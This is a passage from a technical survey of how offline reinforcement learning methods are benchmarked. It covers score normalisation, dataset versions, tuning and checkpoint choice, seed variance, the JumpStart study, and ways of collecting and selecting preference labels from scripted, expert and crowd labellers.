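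Changing the reference cannot change the order of the algorithms on a single dataset, because it rescales every return in the same way, but it can change the order of their averages over several datasets. Suppose algorithm A beats algorithm B by 1,000 units of return on HalfCheetah and loses by 10 normalized points on another task. With a reference of 12,000, A's lead on HalfCheetah is about 8 points, so B has the higher average. With a reference of 5,000, the lead is 20 points, so A has the higher average.

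Using the dataset average also makes imitation look better than it is. A policy that perfectly copies the recorded behavior scores 100 on every dataset, however poor the recordings, whereas under D4RL's convention it scores low when the recordings are mediocre.

Publishing raw returns next to normalised scores helps readers catch mistakes. In D4RL's normalised results, CQL scores 79.2 on Walker2d's medium data and 58.0 on Hopper's. Fu and colleagues' raw returns, 2,664 for Walker2d and 2,557 for Hopper, convert to 58 and 79, so the two scores were evidently swapped during conversion.

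### Versions of the data

Two papers that report a score on Hopper's medium dataset may have used different versions of it. After the first release, Fu and colleagues issued new Gym-MuJoCo datasets, labelled v2, which fixed a problem with Hopper's performance and errors in the stored joint positions and velocities. According to *Value Memory Graph* (2022), the newer AntMaze, kitchen and Adroit datasets contain the same transitions as the old ones but correct some accompanying information, such as wrong termination steps.

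Wrongly marking a step as terminal can badly distort an algorithm's value estimates. If a robot receives a reward of 1 per step and could keep walking indefinitely, its current state has a value of about 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the recording stops because time ran out but the dataset marks the last step as a fall, the Q-learning target for that step is only 1. The algorithm then learns a value that is far too low for a posture from which the robot could have kept walking.

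Omi and colleagues point out that authors sometimes copy baseline scores from a paper that used v0 into a table of v2 results. The comparison looks fair, but the baseline was never trained on the v2 data.

D4RL's code is unmaintained and depends on old versions of Gym and the MuJoCo physics simulator. A notice on its page directs users to Gymnasium and Minari, which the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains. In November 2026 Younis and colleagues described Minari's regenerated version of D4RL, which has 31 datasets: six for AntMaze, eight for a point maze, twelve for Adroit, three for the kitchen and two for a small grid world. They followed the original procedures where they could, but the new recordings are not bit-identical to the originals because the simulators have changed.

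According to the notice, all of D4RL's datasets have moved to Minari, but the regenerated collection has no Gym-MuJoCo locomotion data. Minari has a separate MuJoCo collection, recorded from newly trained agents at up to three skill levels (simple, medium and expert). These levels are not mixtures, so the collection has no counterpart to D4RL's medium-replay and medium-expert datasets.

Several kinds of score therefore do not belong in the same table:

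- Scores on D4RL's v0 locomotion data and scores on v2.
- Scores on Minari's MuJoCo collection and scores on D4RL's locomotion data, because both the recordings and the experts differ.
- Scores on Minari's point maze and scores on D4RL's Maze2D. In the newer task the policy receives a goal, and the reference returns are different.
- Scores from the best checkpoint of a training run and scores from the last one.

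Younis and colleagues also warn against comparing new AntMaze results with old ones. Published scores for the medium-sized "play" maze, all on a scale of 0 to 100, show how large the gaps can be.

| Data and procedure | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| Original D4RL data, mostly default settings | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Minari's data, version 1, heavy tuning, last checkpoint | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| Minari's data, version 2, published settings, best checkpoint | 36.7 | 33.0 |

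The rows come from Fu et al., Omi et al. and Younis et al. CQL is far ahead in one row, far behind in another and slightly behind in the third. The data, tuning and choice of checkpoint all changed together, so these numbers don't show how much each contributed to the differences.

Dataset names can mislead because papers define them differently. In D4RL's kitchen data, the "partial" demonstrations include full solutions, while the "mixed" ones never complete all four subtasks. Younis and colleagues reverse these definitions and Omi and colleagues keep them, although both groups used Minari's kitchen data.

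To prevent mismatches between training and testing, Minari stores a dataset with a specification of its environment, the random seed of each episode, and any software versions the dataset's creator lists as required. The specification includes any *wrappers*, which are small programs that modify an environment, for instance by shrinking its images. A user can rebuild the environment from this specification with one command, and a dataset can carry a second specification if the test differs from the task during recording. With the stored seed, the same policy can produce the same episode again. Minari compares the listed software versions with those the user has installed.

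This works only if the creator records everything. Omi and colleagues found that wrappers were sometimes missing from Minari, as in its Atari datasets, so they had to recover them from the scripts that generated the data.

### Tuning in the simulator

Every offline RL algorithm has *hyperparameters*, settings that the researcher chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the strength of the pessimism. In supervised learning, researchers hold back part of the data and choose the settings that predict it best. *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this does not work for a policy, because researchers can use held-out transitions to measure how well a network predicts recorded actions or next states, but not how well a new policy would perform. The most important setting is arguably how closely the policy should follow the recorded behaviour. To choose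 it from data alone, a researcher would need to know at what point the value estimates stop being reliable.

Fu and colleagues set aside some tasks for tuning and others for evaluation, as RL Unplugged does. In Adroit, for example, researchers would tune on the pen and door tasks and report results on the hammer and ball tasks. In locomotion, they would tune on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and report results on Hopper and the four-legged Ant.

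Later papers mostly ignored the division. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the papers introducing two leading algorithms, CQL and Fisher-BRC, did not mention any split between tuning and evaluation. Both papers had made small changes to the underlying online algorithm, such as a different network architecture. Removing these changes sharply reduced performance on many of the locomotion datasets. The changes may well help on other tasks too, but the original papers gave no evidence of that, since their authors presumably chose them with D4RL in mind.

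Four years later, *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) concluded that many researchers still tune extensively in the test environment and report only the final score. Some use different hyperparameter settings, or different ranges of settings, for each task. The paper defines a method as an algorithm together with one fixed range for each hyperparameter, so it counts this practice as proposing a different method for each task.

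Trying more settings of an algorithm produces a higher best score even if the algorithm is no better. Suppose the scores from an algorithm's possible settings are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A single setting will score 50 on average, the best of ten about 65, and the best of a hundred about 75. An algorithm tuned with a hundred trials can therefore beat an equally good one tuned with ten.

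*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) uses the term *online evaluation budget* for the number of policies a researcher may test on the target task. Under D4RL's division of tasks, the budget is one. The paper reanalyses published results and finds that the ranking of two algorithms, CRR and BREMEN, reverses once the budget reaches eight. The better choice therefore depends on whether a reader can run only a few tests on a real machine or many in a simulator, which a single published score does not show.

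Jackson and colleagues propose a way to report the whole relationship:

1. Draw settings at random from the method's fixed ranges and train a policy with each. They trained 20 policies per algorithm and dataset.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and save the scores.
3. Pick eight of the policies at random and simulate a user who tests them one episode at a time. A standard rule for such problems, the upper confidence bound, decides which policy to test next, favouring those that look good or have had few tests.
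4. After each episode, note the true average score of the policy that currently looks best.
5. Repeat this many times and plot the average score against the number of test episodes.

The procedure was applied to ten algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, and none was best in every case. ReBRAC, which modifies an online algorithm by penalizing departures from the recorded actions, ranked first on five datasets for at least some budgets, and IQL did so on four. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth outside the locomotion tasks, on which they were originally tested.

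More testing sometimes led to a worse choice of policy. On Hopper's medium data, some ReBRAC policies had a lower average score than others but occasionally produced an outstanding episode. Jackson and colleagues call these *distractor policies*, and a user who has seen only one episode of each policy may pick one. Methods that treat each test as an exact measurement would miss this effect.

The nine datasets include HalfCheetah, Walker2d and pen-twirling, which D4RL had set aside for tuning. Evaluating on them is less of a problem here because the procedure counts the episodes used for tuning.

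Researchers can also try to choose settings from the recorded data alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, trains policies with many different settings and ranks them by their average Q-value at the end of training. This takes no extra work, but it can favour the wrong policy because offline training tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. Fitted Q evaluation, which learns a separate value estimate for each finished policy, can often rank policies without new interaction, according to earlier work that Omi and colleagues cite.

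### Choosing when to stop

A training run saves a series of policies, called *checkpoints*, and the researcher has to choose which one to score. Choosing the one that does best in the simulator is another form of tuning. This isn't possible in an offline setting, because the researcher would have to try each checkpoint in the real world before choosing.

The choice of when to stop training affects the reported score more offline than online. Fujimoto and Gu compared the last ten evaluations of each training run and found that performance was stable by then for policies trained online but still varied widely for those trained offline. A single offline policy could also have a reasonable average over ten test episodes and still do very badly in one of them. Fujimoto and Gu saw this in every offline algorithm they tested, including their own, TD3+BC, which adds only a behaviour cloning term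 and state normalisation to an online method. In their view, offline evaluation should by definition happen only once.

Younis and colleagues nevertheless report the best checkpoint. They argue that methods such as CQL and TD3+BC can diverge late in training on narrow data, so the last checkpoint understates what the method achieved. They acknowledge that their scores are optimistic and say readers should compare them only with other best-checkpoint scores. The best checkpoint is useful for showing that a dataset contains enough information to learn the task, which was their main concern with their new recordings. The last checkpoint is closer to what a user without a simulator would get.

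### Seeds and summary statistics

Training involves chance. A *seed* is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it affects the network's initial weights and the order of the training data. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds produce different policies, sometimes with very different scores.

Suppose two algorithms average 60 and 50 over five seeds each, and that the scores of each have a standard deviation of 15. The standard error of each average is 15/√5, or about 6.7. The standard error of the difference is

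$$\sqrt{\frac{15^2}{5} + \frac{15^2}{5}} \approx 9.5$$

The difference of 10 is only about one standard error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to 32, so the algorithm with the lower average could be the better one. Even if the true difference were exactly 10, a repeat of the experiment would rank the two algorithms in the wrong order about one time in seven. With the same averages and spread, the difference would reach two standard errors at 18 seeds per algorithm, but D4RL's first evaluation and Minari's both used three.

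Testing also adds noise. If an ant truly reaches its goal half the time, its measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points over 100 test episodes and about 16 over ten. Scores that record only success or failure are also coarse. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, Diaz (2026) found that when two AI agents attempted the same task, their success scores tied about 75% of the time. Accounting for how quickly each agent made progress reduced ties to about 35%.

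Researchers then have to summarise results over many datasets. For example, eight invented scores of 0, 10, 40, 44, 60, 72, 90 and 300 have a mean of 77, much of it due to the 300. The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, which gives 54. It uses more of the scores than the median, which depends only on the middle one or two.

The *optimality gap* measures the average shortfall from a target. With a target of 100, the shortfalls are 100, 90, 60, 56, 40, 28, 10 and 0, and their average is 48. A lower gap is better, and a score above the target counts as a shortfall of 0.

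The interquartile mean can leave out complete failure on a quarter of the datasets, and the optimality gap does not count improvement beyond the reference score. The second problem is serious when the reference is the dataset's average score, because a method that copies the recorded behavior then has almost no gap, and the statistic barely distinguishes it from a method that does much better.

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. They draw scores at random from their results, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, then recompute the statistic. The spread of the statistic over many repetitions gives a confidence interval. Resampling the seeds shows how much the result might change if they trained again on the same data, while resampling the datasets shows how much it depends on the choice of tasks, which is often a much larger source of uncertainty.

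### JumpStart: how rankings change

JumpStart, from September 2026, measures these effects on a large scale. Omi and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU hours. Half of the datasets are continuous-control tasks from Minari, and half are recordings of Atari games. For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, they tried about 200 settings. They scored the last checkpoint of each run over 100 episodes.

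Five of the ten algorithms use imitation or sequence prediction and do not use Q-values: behaviour cloning, Diffusion Policy, Decision Transformer, VQ-BeT and ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. A sixth, BCP, clones only the best-scoring episodes. The other four, CQL, IQL, ReBRAC and BCQ, estimate Q-values, and BCQ considers only actions that resemble the recorded ones.

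#### The effect of tuning

To test whether tuning can change a conclusion, Omi and colleagues ran the original code of five algorithms with the published settings, or the closest available ones, and compared the results with those of their own tuned policies on 49 datasets. BCQ outperformed IQL with the published settings, but after tuning, IQL did better on both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. A comparison based on the published settings would therefore have led anyone able to tune to choose the worse of the two.

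Omi and colleagues looked at how many trials a search needs. On the continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising. They suggest 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, though rankings in continuous control can still change after that.

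The setting most strongly associated with an algorithm's score varies from one dataset to another. On Atari, it was the learning rate for all five algorithms tested there. In continuous control, it was the discount factor for BCQ and the strength of the penalty on unrecorded actions for ReBRAC. Researchers who tune only the learning rate may therefore miss a more important setting.

Omi and colleagues built better default settings for users who cannot tune on their own task. They pooled the best 10% of trials from each of a group of environments and used the median value of each setting. On 25 environments left out of this process, the new defaults achieved an interquartile mean of 0.70, compared with 0.47 for a standard library's defaults and 0.93 after full tuning on the target task.

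This experiment nearly follows the division of tasks that D4RL recommended, since all the tuning is done on other tasks. It suggests that about half of the benefit of tuning remains when the researcher has no access to the target task. The other half depends on a simulator that a real user may not have. JumpStart's main rankings include that half because they average the top quarter of settings for each algorithm and dataset, which Omi and colleagues could identify only by testing the policies.

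#### The effect of seeds

Omi and colleagues compared how much scores varied between hyperparameter settings and between random seeds for 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Scores varied more between settings in 92% of the combinations, or in 83% after removing outlying settings. Running more seeds of a badly tuned baseline therefore gives a more precise estimate of its score but does not correct for the bad tuning.

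Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Two well-tuned algorithms can still differ by chance, so standard errors still matter when comparing them. To check their main rankings, Omi and colleagues retrained one good setting for each combination with five seeds and obtained nearly the same order.

#### The effect of the datasets

Omi and colleagues compare rankings with *Kendall's τ*, which is the number of algorithm pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. τ is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones, and −1 for reversed ones. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so if 36 pairs are in the same order and 9 are in opposite orders, τ is (36 − 9)/45, or 0.6.

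They then drew thousands of random subsets of their 57 continuous-control datasets and measured how often a subset had a different winner from the full collection on both summary statistics.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

Many well-known papers used collections of this size. Omi and colleagues also searched the subsets and found one with 12 datasets in which ACT came first by a clear margin, one with 10 in which Decision Transformer did, and another with 12 in which BCQ did. An author could find a respectable-looking benchmark to favor a chosen algorithm. The percentages probably understate the problem for separate benchmarks, because each subset is part of the full collection it is compared with.

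The rankings also depended on where the data came from. Omi and colleagues sorted the datasets by whether they came from people, trained agents, scripted programs, cloned policies, or a planner combined with a trained agent. ACT did best on human data, IQL on data from trained agents, BCQ on scripted data, and Decision Transformer on data from cloned policies. The average τ between the rankings for two sources was about 0.17, so the rankings agreed on the order of only about 58% of pairs of algorithms.

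Much of the low agreement is due to small groups. Every data source except trained agents had only four to eight datasets, and random groups of the same sizes had a τ of only about 0.26. The source of the data seems to lower agreement further, but there is only weak evidence that a specific algorithm is best on a given source, such as the four cloned datasets.

#### The overall ranking

ACT came first overall on the continuous-control datasets and BCP came first on Atari, on both statistics. Plain behaviour cloning came second on Atari and near the middle in continuous control, better than in earlier comparisons. Omi and colleagues credit tuning for this. Their normalisation, which favours cloned policies, probably helped as well.

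Many of the differences between algorithms are small. On the 28 MuJoCo datasets, seven of the ten algorithms had interquartile means between 1.017 and 1.035, with confidence intervals of roughly ±0.03 to ±0.05. On Adroit, the intervals were about ±0.5 for most algorithms because scores range from almost zero to more than 2. The gaps were much clearer on AntMaze, where ACT scored 0.745 on the large "play" maze and plain cloning scored 0.007.

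CQL did worst overall in continuous control but came third of five on Atari. Because this contradicts the original CQL results, Omi and colleagues also ran the original code on Minari's data. It did about as badly as their own version, so an error in their implementation is unlikely. Earlier studies had also found CQL unusually sensitive to its settings and to the data.

Since no algorithm won everywhere, Omi and colleagues trained a program to recommend three algorithms for a new dataset, based on features such as the source of the recordings, the length of the episodes and the distribution of returns. They tested it on families of environments excluded from its training. The true winner was among the three recommendations for 63.2% of datasets, compared with 47.4% when they always recommended the three algorithms with the best averages. If a user tried all three and kept the best, the average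 loss relative to the true winner fell from 0.091 to 0.030. A user without a simulator could not try all three and would still have to choose one from the recorded data.

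## Adding preference labels to recorded behaviour

The comparisons so far gave every algorithm the true rewards. Preparing the same recordings for methods that learn from preferences takes five steps:

1. Delete the rewards from the recorded transitions.
2. Cut the episodes into segments of equal length.
3. Choose pairs of segments.
4. Obtain a label for each pair from a person or a program.
5. Publish the labels, with the position of each segment in the dataset.

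A dataset can still contain clues about the task after its rewards are deleted. It usually marks the end of each episode, and in Hopper an early end means that the robot fell.

Longer segments show labellers more context, such as whether an ant is heading for the goal or wandering. But a choice between two segments conveys at most one bit of information, and with 200-step segments the reward model has to spread that bit over 400 predicted rewards. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park et al., 2023), which introduced a transformer-based reward model, used 100 steps and showed each segment as a three-second video. In Hopper, 100 steps cover only 0.8 seconds of simulated time, so the labeller watches in slow motion. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao et al., 2024), the largest collection of human labels discussed here, used 200 steps for walking robots and mazes, 50 for a robotic hand and for driving, and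 40 for Atari games.

The labelled pairs usually cover a small part of the data, so the reward model has to generalise to the rest. For example, a hundred pairs of 100-step segments contain at most 20,000 steps, or 1% of a medium-expert dataset with two million.

Publishing positions in the dataset instead of copies of the recordings keeps the files small, but it also ties the labels to one version of the dataset. Step 50,000 of D4RL's AntMaze data is a different moment from step 50,000 of the version that Minari regenerated, so labels made for D4RL's recordings can't be used with Minari's.

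### Programs as labellers

A *scripted teacher* is a program that uses the true reward to label pairs of segments. The simplest version adds up the rewards in each segment and picks the segment with the higher total. It costs almost nothing to run, produces as many labels as a researcher wants and gives the same answers every time. Shin and colleagues used such error-free labels to compare ways of choosing pairs, so that human error would not affect the results.

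Such a teacher can give arbitrary labels when rewards are sparse. Most AntMaze segments never reach the goal and have a return of zero. Under the rule in *B-Pref*, the teacher prefers the first segment only if its return is strictly higher, and otherwise prefers the second. It would therefore always prefer the second of two failed attempts, and the reward model would be trained to fit that label. *B-Pref* avoids the problem by using only tasks with frequent rewards.

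A less perfect teacher draws its answers at random from the Bradley–Terry model. *B-Pref* adds two settings to the formula:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta R_1}}{e^{\beta R_1} + e^{\beta R_2}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t^i$$

H is the number of steps in a segment. The constant β sets how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the teacher picks either segment with equal probability, and as β grows it approaches the error-free teacher. With γ = 1, R₁ and R₂ are the undiscounted returns of the two segments.

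The same β can make the teacher almost perfect on one task and poor on another, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. *B-Pref* uses β = 1. At that value, if two 100-step Hopper segments differ in average speed by 0.1 metres per second, their returns differ by 10, and the teacher picks the faster one with a probability of 0.99995. In AntMaze, the return of a segment that reaches the goal is only 1 higher than that of a segment that doesn't, so the teacher picks the successful one with a probability of 0.73.

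*B-Pref* also simulates four human faults:

- **Mistakes.** The teacher swaps its answer with probability ε = 0.1.
- **Ties.** It declares the segments equal if |R₁ − R₂| < δ_equal, a threshold that the researcher sets.
- **Skipping.** It discards the pair if the larger of R₁ and R₂ is below another threshold, δ_skip, because neither segment shows the desired behaviour.
- **Short-sightedness.** It sets γ to 0.9, so that rewards near the end of the clip count most. The last step counts fully, a step ten earlier counts for 0.35 and a step fifty earlier for 0.005. In a 100-step segment, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight.

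The benchmark simulates one fault at a time, which shows the effect of each but does not reproduce a person who has all of them. It was used to test two online preference-learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms often did badly when the teacher made mistakes or sampled its labels from a Bradley–Terry model. Ties and skipped comparisons did little harm, and on a four-legged robot they gave better results than perfect labels. One possible reason is that forcing a choice between two nearly equal segments trains the reward model on a difference that hardly exists.

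The loss function helps to explain why random mistakes do damage. Suppose an otherwise perfect teacher swaps 10% of its answers at random, however obvious the right answer is. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the frequency of the labels, 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, between the two segments' summed rewards. The labels therefore push the model towards the same gap for every pair, whether one robot was slightly faster or the other fell over, and information about how much better one segment was gets lost.

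### Experts as labellers

Kim and colleagues labelled their pairs of segments themselves, arguing that control tasks need labellers who understand robots and that crowdworkers might give noisy answers. They drew the pairs uniformly at random and could mark the two segments in a pair as equal.

| Recordings | Pairs per dataset |
|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium mazes | 100 |
| AntMaze, large mazes | 1,000 |
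| Hopper and Walker2d, medium-replay | 500 |
| Hopper and Walker2d, medium-expert | 100 |
| Robot arm, one skilled operator | 100 |
| Robot arm, six operators of varying skill | 500 |

The labellers followed written criteria. In Hopper, the robot should move as far to the right as possible while using little energy, but a robot that lands unsteadily ranks lower even if it travels further. In AntMaze, an ant that has fallen over or is walking away from the goal ranks lower even if it is closer to the goal. With the robot arm, grasping the object matters most. When two segments were almost equal on the main criterion, the labellers compared how far the robot or the object had moved.

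The reported labelling times are hard to believe. According to the paper, the locomotion medium-expert sets and the large mazes took one to two hours each, and every other dataset took at most ten minutes. But 500 pairs of three-second videos take 25 minutes to play, even side by side. Either the labellers did not watch every clip to the end or some of the paper's figures are mixed up.

In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) reused these human labels for Hopper, Walker2d and Adroit's pen task to test a method that trains a policy on preferences without a reward model. They collected new labels by the same procedure for their remaining tasks, including two of the kitchen datasets. Each of their preference datasets has between 100 and 500 labels.

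Experts probably label more carefully than most people, but the experts here had also designed the methods being tested and, in Kim and colleagues' case, written the criteria. Labels from such a small group are weak evidence of how well a method would work with ordinary users.

Kim and colleagues also trained on scripted labels for the same tasks, which shows how much the source of the labels matters. They compared three reward models: a plain network that scores each step separately, a recurrent network (an LSTM) that also takes earlier steps into account, and their own Preference Transformer. They averaged the scores over four datasets, with eight runs on each.

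| Tasks | Labels | Plain network | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |

On the walking tasks, the LSTM scores highest with scripted labels and Preference Transformer scores highest with human ones. This is weak evidence that scripted labels give the wrong ranking, because the reversal depends on Hopper's medium-expert dataset. Preference Transformer scored 39 there with scripted labels and 69 with human labels, both with a standard deviation of about 30. Without that dataset, it leads with either kind of label. The two simpler models' drop with human labels is better supported, since both scored lower on all three groups of tasks, including the robot arm.

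### Crowdworkers as labellers

Yuan and colleagues wanted labels closer to those a company could buy. They hired about 100 people aged 18 to 45, none of whom had worked on reinforcement learning or robotics. The annotators used a web platform that many people can work on at once. It draws segments from a dataset, plays them next to a description of the task and stores their answers in a standard format.

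The platform accepts five types of feedback:

- **Comparative:** which of two segments is better, or whether they are equal.
- **Attribute:** which of two segments shows more of a named quality, such as speed.
- **Evaluative:** a rating for one segment, for example good, average or bad.
- **Visual:** which objects in an image matter. The software outlines every object and the annotator removes the irrelevant ones.
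- **Keypoint:** which moments in a segment matter, such as picking up a key.

For comparisons, each annotator received written criteria much like those of Kim and colleagues, and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. For Atari, they also asked annotators to play each game for at least ten minutes. The researchers mixed in a few expert-labelled items and discarded work that fell below a set accuracy.

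To check this procedure, they themselves labelled 300 segments of a driving task, which was to turn left across a junction. Five crowdworkers then labelled 100 segments each in three conditions: with the task description alone, with the examples added, and with both the examples and the accuracy filter. Agreement with the expert labels rose with each addition and reached 98%.

That figure is probably higher than it would be for most tasks. The filter raises agreement by removing answers that differ from the experts'. The rules for the left turn also leave little to judgement, whereas deciding whether a robot is walking "normally" is harder. A car that reaches the finish beats one that doesn't, a car that stays on the road without colliding beats one that fails to, and otherwise the faster car wins.

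#### The size of the collection

The paper reports more than 15 million steps over 30 tasks. This number refers to steps of recorded behaviour, not labels, since the 62,000 queries in its datasets contain 16.2 million steps if both segments of each pair count. There are 2,000 queries for each of 29 tasks, plus 4,000 for a walking robot that annotators judged on five attributes. The collection still has two to twenty times as many labels per dataset as the expert sets from Kim and colleagues.

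#### Crowd labels against scripted labels

Yuan and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of label and then ran three offline algorithms. The table shows results for a plain reward network and two of the algorithms, averaged over three seeds. It omits TD3+BC because that algorithm's true-reward scores on Walker2d are identical to IQL's, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

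| Tasks | Algorithm | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, nine datasets | IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| | CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| AntMaze, six datasets | IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| | CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 |
| Adroit, nine datasets | IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

On locomotion tasks, the source of the labels changes the average score by less than a point, while switching from IQL to CQL lowers it by about 23 points. A researcher who tested a new reward model with only one of these algorithms could easily mistake the algorithm's weakness for a fault in the labels.

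In the Adroit row, whether scripted or crowd labels have the higher average depends on the three expert datasets. The results include crowd-label scores for all nine datasets, but the list of released labels covers only the human and cloned recordings. On hammering, one of the expert datasets, the crowd-label score is 91 with a standard deviation of 62, so at least one of the three runs must have gone badly wrong. Scripted labels have the higher average across all nine datasets, but without the expert datasets they average 19.3 and crowd labels average 21.1.

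Agents trained on crowd labels also scored higher than those trained on scripted labels on all five Atari games. The differences are within one standard deviation for Boxing, Enduro and Pong, but large for Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and Qbert (about 11,300 against 8,200). Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple reward leaves out, but they did not test this explanation.

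Attribute feedback suits qualities that no simulator measures. For the walking robot, the annotators compared speed, stride, torso height, preference for one leg and "humanness". The resulting policy could change its speed and height on command. Five evaluators watched three clips made at different humanness settings without knowing which was which. All five identified the most human-like clip, and four identified the least human-like. Keypoints helped in Maze2D. Giving TD3+BC the next predicted keypoint as a subgoal raised its score on the medium maze from 59.5 to 131.7, although this result also came from only three seeds, with standard deviations above 30.

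### Choosing which pairs to label

Choosing pairs at random is simple and does not depend on any particular reward model. This suits a published dataset, because later researchers will train reward models that did not exist when the pairs were chosen. However, random selection can produce many redundant labels. In a medium-expert dataset, about half of all random pairs compare an expert with a half-trained agent, and most of the labels for those pairs provide the same information.

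*Active* selection uses a partly trained reward model to choose the pairs whose labels would improve it most. This can reduce the number of labels needed, which helps when human labelling is expensive, but the labeller has to wait while the model retrains between rounds. The pairs are also chosen to suit that model, so a benchmark built this way could favour similar methods.

#### Disagreement within an ensemble

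The method of Shin and colleagues, called OPRL, measures uncertainty with an ensemble, which is a group of reward models that start from different random weights. Each model predicts which segment of a pair is better. If a fraction p of them choose the first, the disagreement is

$$p(1-p)$$

OPRL measures how much its models disagree about a pair of recorded segments by multiplying the fractions of models that prefer each segment. With five models, a three-to-two split gives 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, a four-to-one split gives 0.16 and a unanimous vote gives 0. The maximum, 0.25, requires an even split. OPRL computes this number for many random pairs and selects the pair with the highest value for labelling.

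Counting votes ignores each model's confidence. Two models that put the probability at 0.51 and 0.49 disagree as much by this measure as two that put it at 0.95 and 0.05. In the first case, the two segments may be equally good, and a label would then add no information. Shin and colleagues therefore also tried *information gain*, which is the entropy (uncertainty, in bits) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In both examples the averaged prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The predictions of 0.95 and 0.05 each have an entropy of 0.29 bits, so the information gain is 0.71 bits. For the predictions of 0.51 and 0.49, the gain is almost zero.

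Selecting pairs by disagreement worked better than selecting them by information gain on the mazes. On Maze2D's medium maze, the reward models started with five random pairs and received one more in each of ten rounds. Disagreement scored 86.4, compared with 71.6 for random selection and 71.0 for information gain, where 100 is the score of the same offline algorithm with the true reward.

These scores are averages over three seeds with error-free scripted labels, and the results table gives no standard deviations. Choosing pairs by disagreement scored higher than choosing them at random on 14 of the table's 16 datasets, though by less than 1.5 points on four of those 14. On a traffic-merging task, random selection scored higher, with 110.1 against 89.0.

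Selecting uncertain pairs also worked better in other experiments. In *B-Pref*'s online tests on the four-legged robot, it gave higher returns than random selection, even though the teacher declared more of the uncertain pairs equal. Choosing segments to cover the widest range of behaviour did not help. On Hopper's medium-replay data, Yuan and colleagues collected 100 new crowd labels with each method and scored 63.3 with pairs chosen by disagreement and 42.8 with random pairs. They report a similar gain on AntMaze, but two of the three AntMaze scores match results the paper lists elsewhere for different experiments, so only the Hopper comparison is usable.

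#### Asking about the policy

A reward model's uncertainty may be highest for behaviour that no good policy would show. For example, labelling how bad it is for a robot to lie on its back does little to improve its walking. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses pairs to label by uncertainty about value, meaning future return.

Their method trains several reward models on resampled versions of the labels so far, and then trains a value function for each with an offline algorithm such as IQL. For segments A and B and value functions Vᵢ and Vⱼ, it looks for the largest value of

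$$\left| \left(V_i(A) - V_j(A)\right) - \left(V_i(B) - V_j(B)\right) \right|$$

Suppose Vᵢ gives A a value of 10 and B a value of 3, while Vⱼ gives them 4 and 8. Vᵢ puts A ahead by 7 and Vⱼ puts B ahead by 4. The expression equals |(10 − 4) − (3 − 8)| = 11, so the pair is worth labelling. Now suppose Vᵢ gives two other segments values of 10 and 9, and Vⱼ gives them 4 and 3. The functions differ by 6 on each segment, but both put the first ahead by 1, so the expression is zero and a label would not help distinguish the functions.

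The method received only ten labels per task. On ten Meta-World robot-arm tasks, it averaged 65.3 over five seeds, against 30.4 for OPRL and 57.0 for IDRL, an older method based on information gain. On AntMaze, it averaged 56.8, against 27.1 for OPRL and 52.8 for IDRL. These gains don't come from the choice of pairs alone, because the method also discounts future rewards more heavily where the value estimates disagree.

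A separate experiment kept the modified discount and changed only how pairs were selected. Over seven Meta-World tasks, random selection averaged 58.1, selection by ensemble disagreement 56.8, and the new rule 83.5. About two-thirds of the new rule's lead over random selection came from two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping.

Choosing queries by disagreement between models brought no overall benefit here, although it had helped in Shin and colleagues' maze. The small number of labels may be part of the reason, since models trained on only a handful can disagree simply because they started from different random weights. The new method needs more computation because it has to update value functions as well as reward models after each label. Yang and colleagues reduce this computation by sharing most of the network between models and searching only a sample of the segments.

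### The limits of recorded behaviour

Labellers can compare only behaviour that appears in the recordings, whatever selection method is used. For example, if no recorded Hopper attempts a backflip, labellers cannot express a preference for one.

Two demonstrations illustrate this limit. Kim and colleagues taught Hopper a double backflip with 300 human labels, and Yuan and colleagues taught a walking robot repeated front flips with 200. Both groups switched to online learning so that the robot could produce new movements for people to compare. Labellers could then also mark down any new movement that the reward model overrated, which they cannot do with a fixed dataset.

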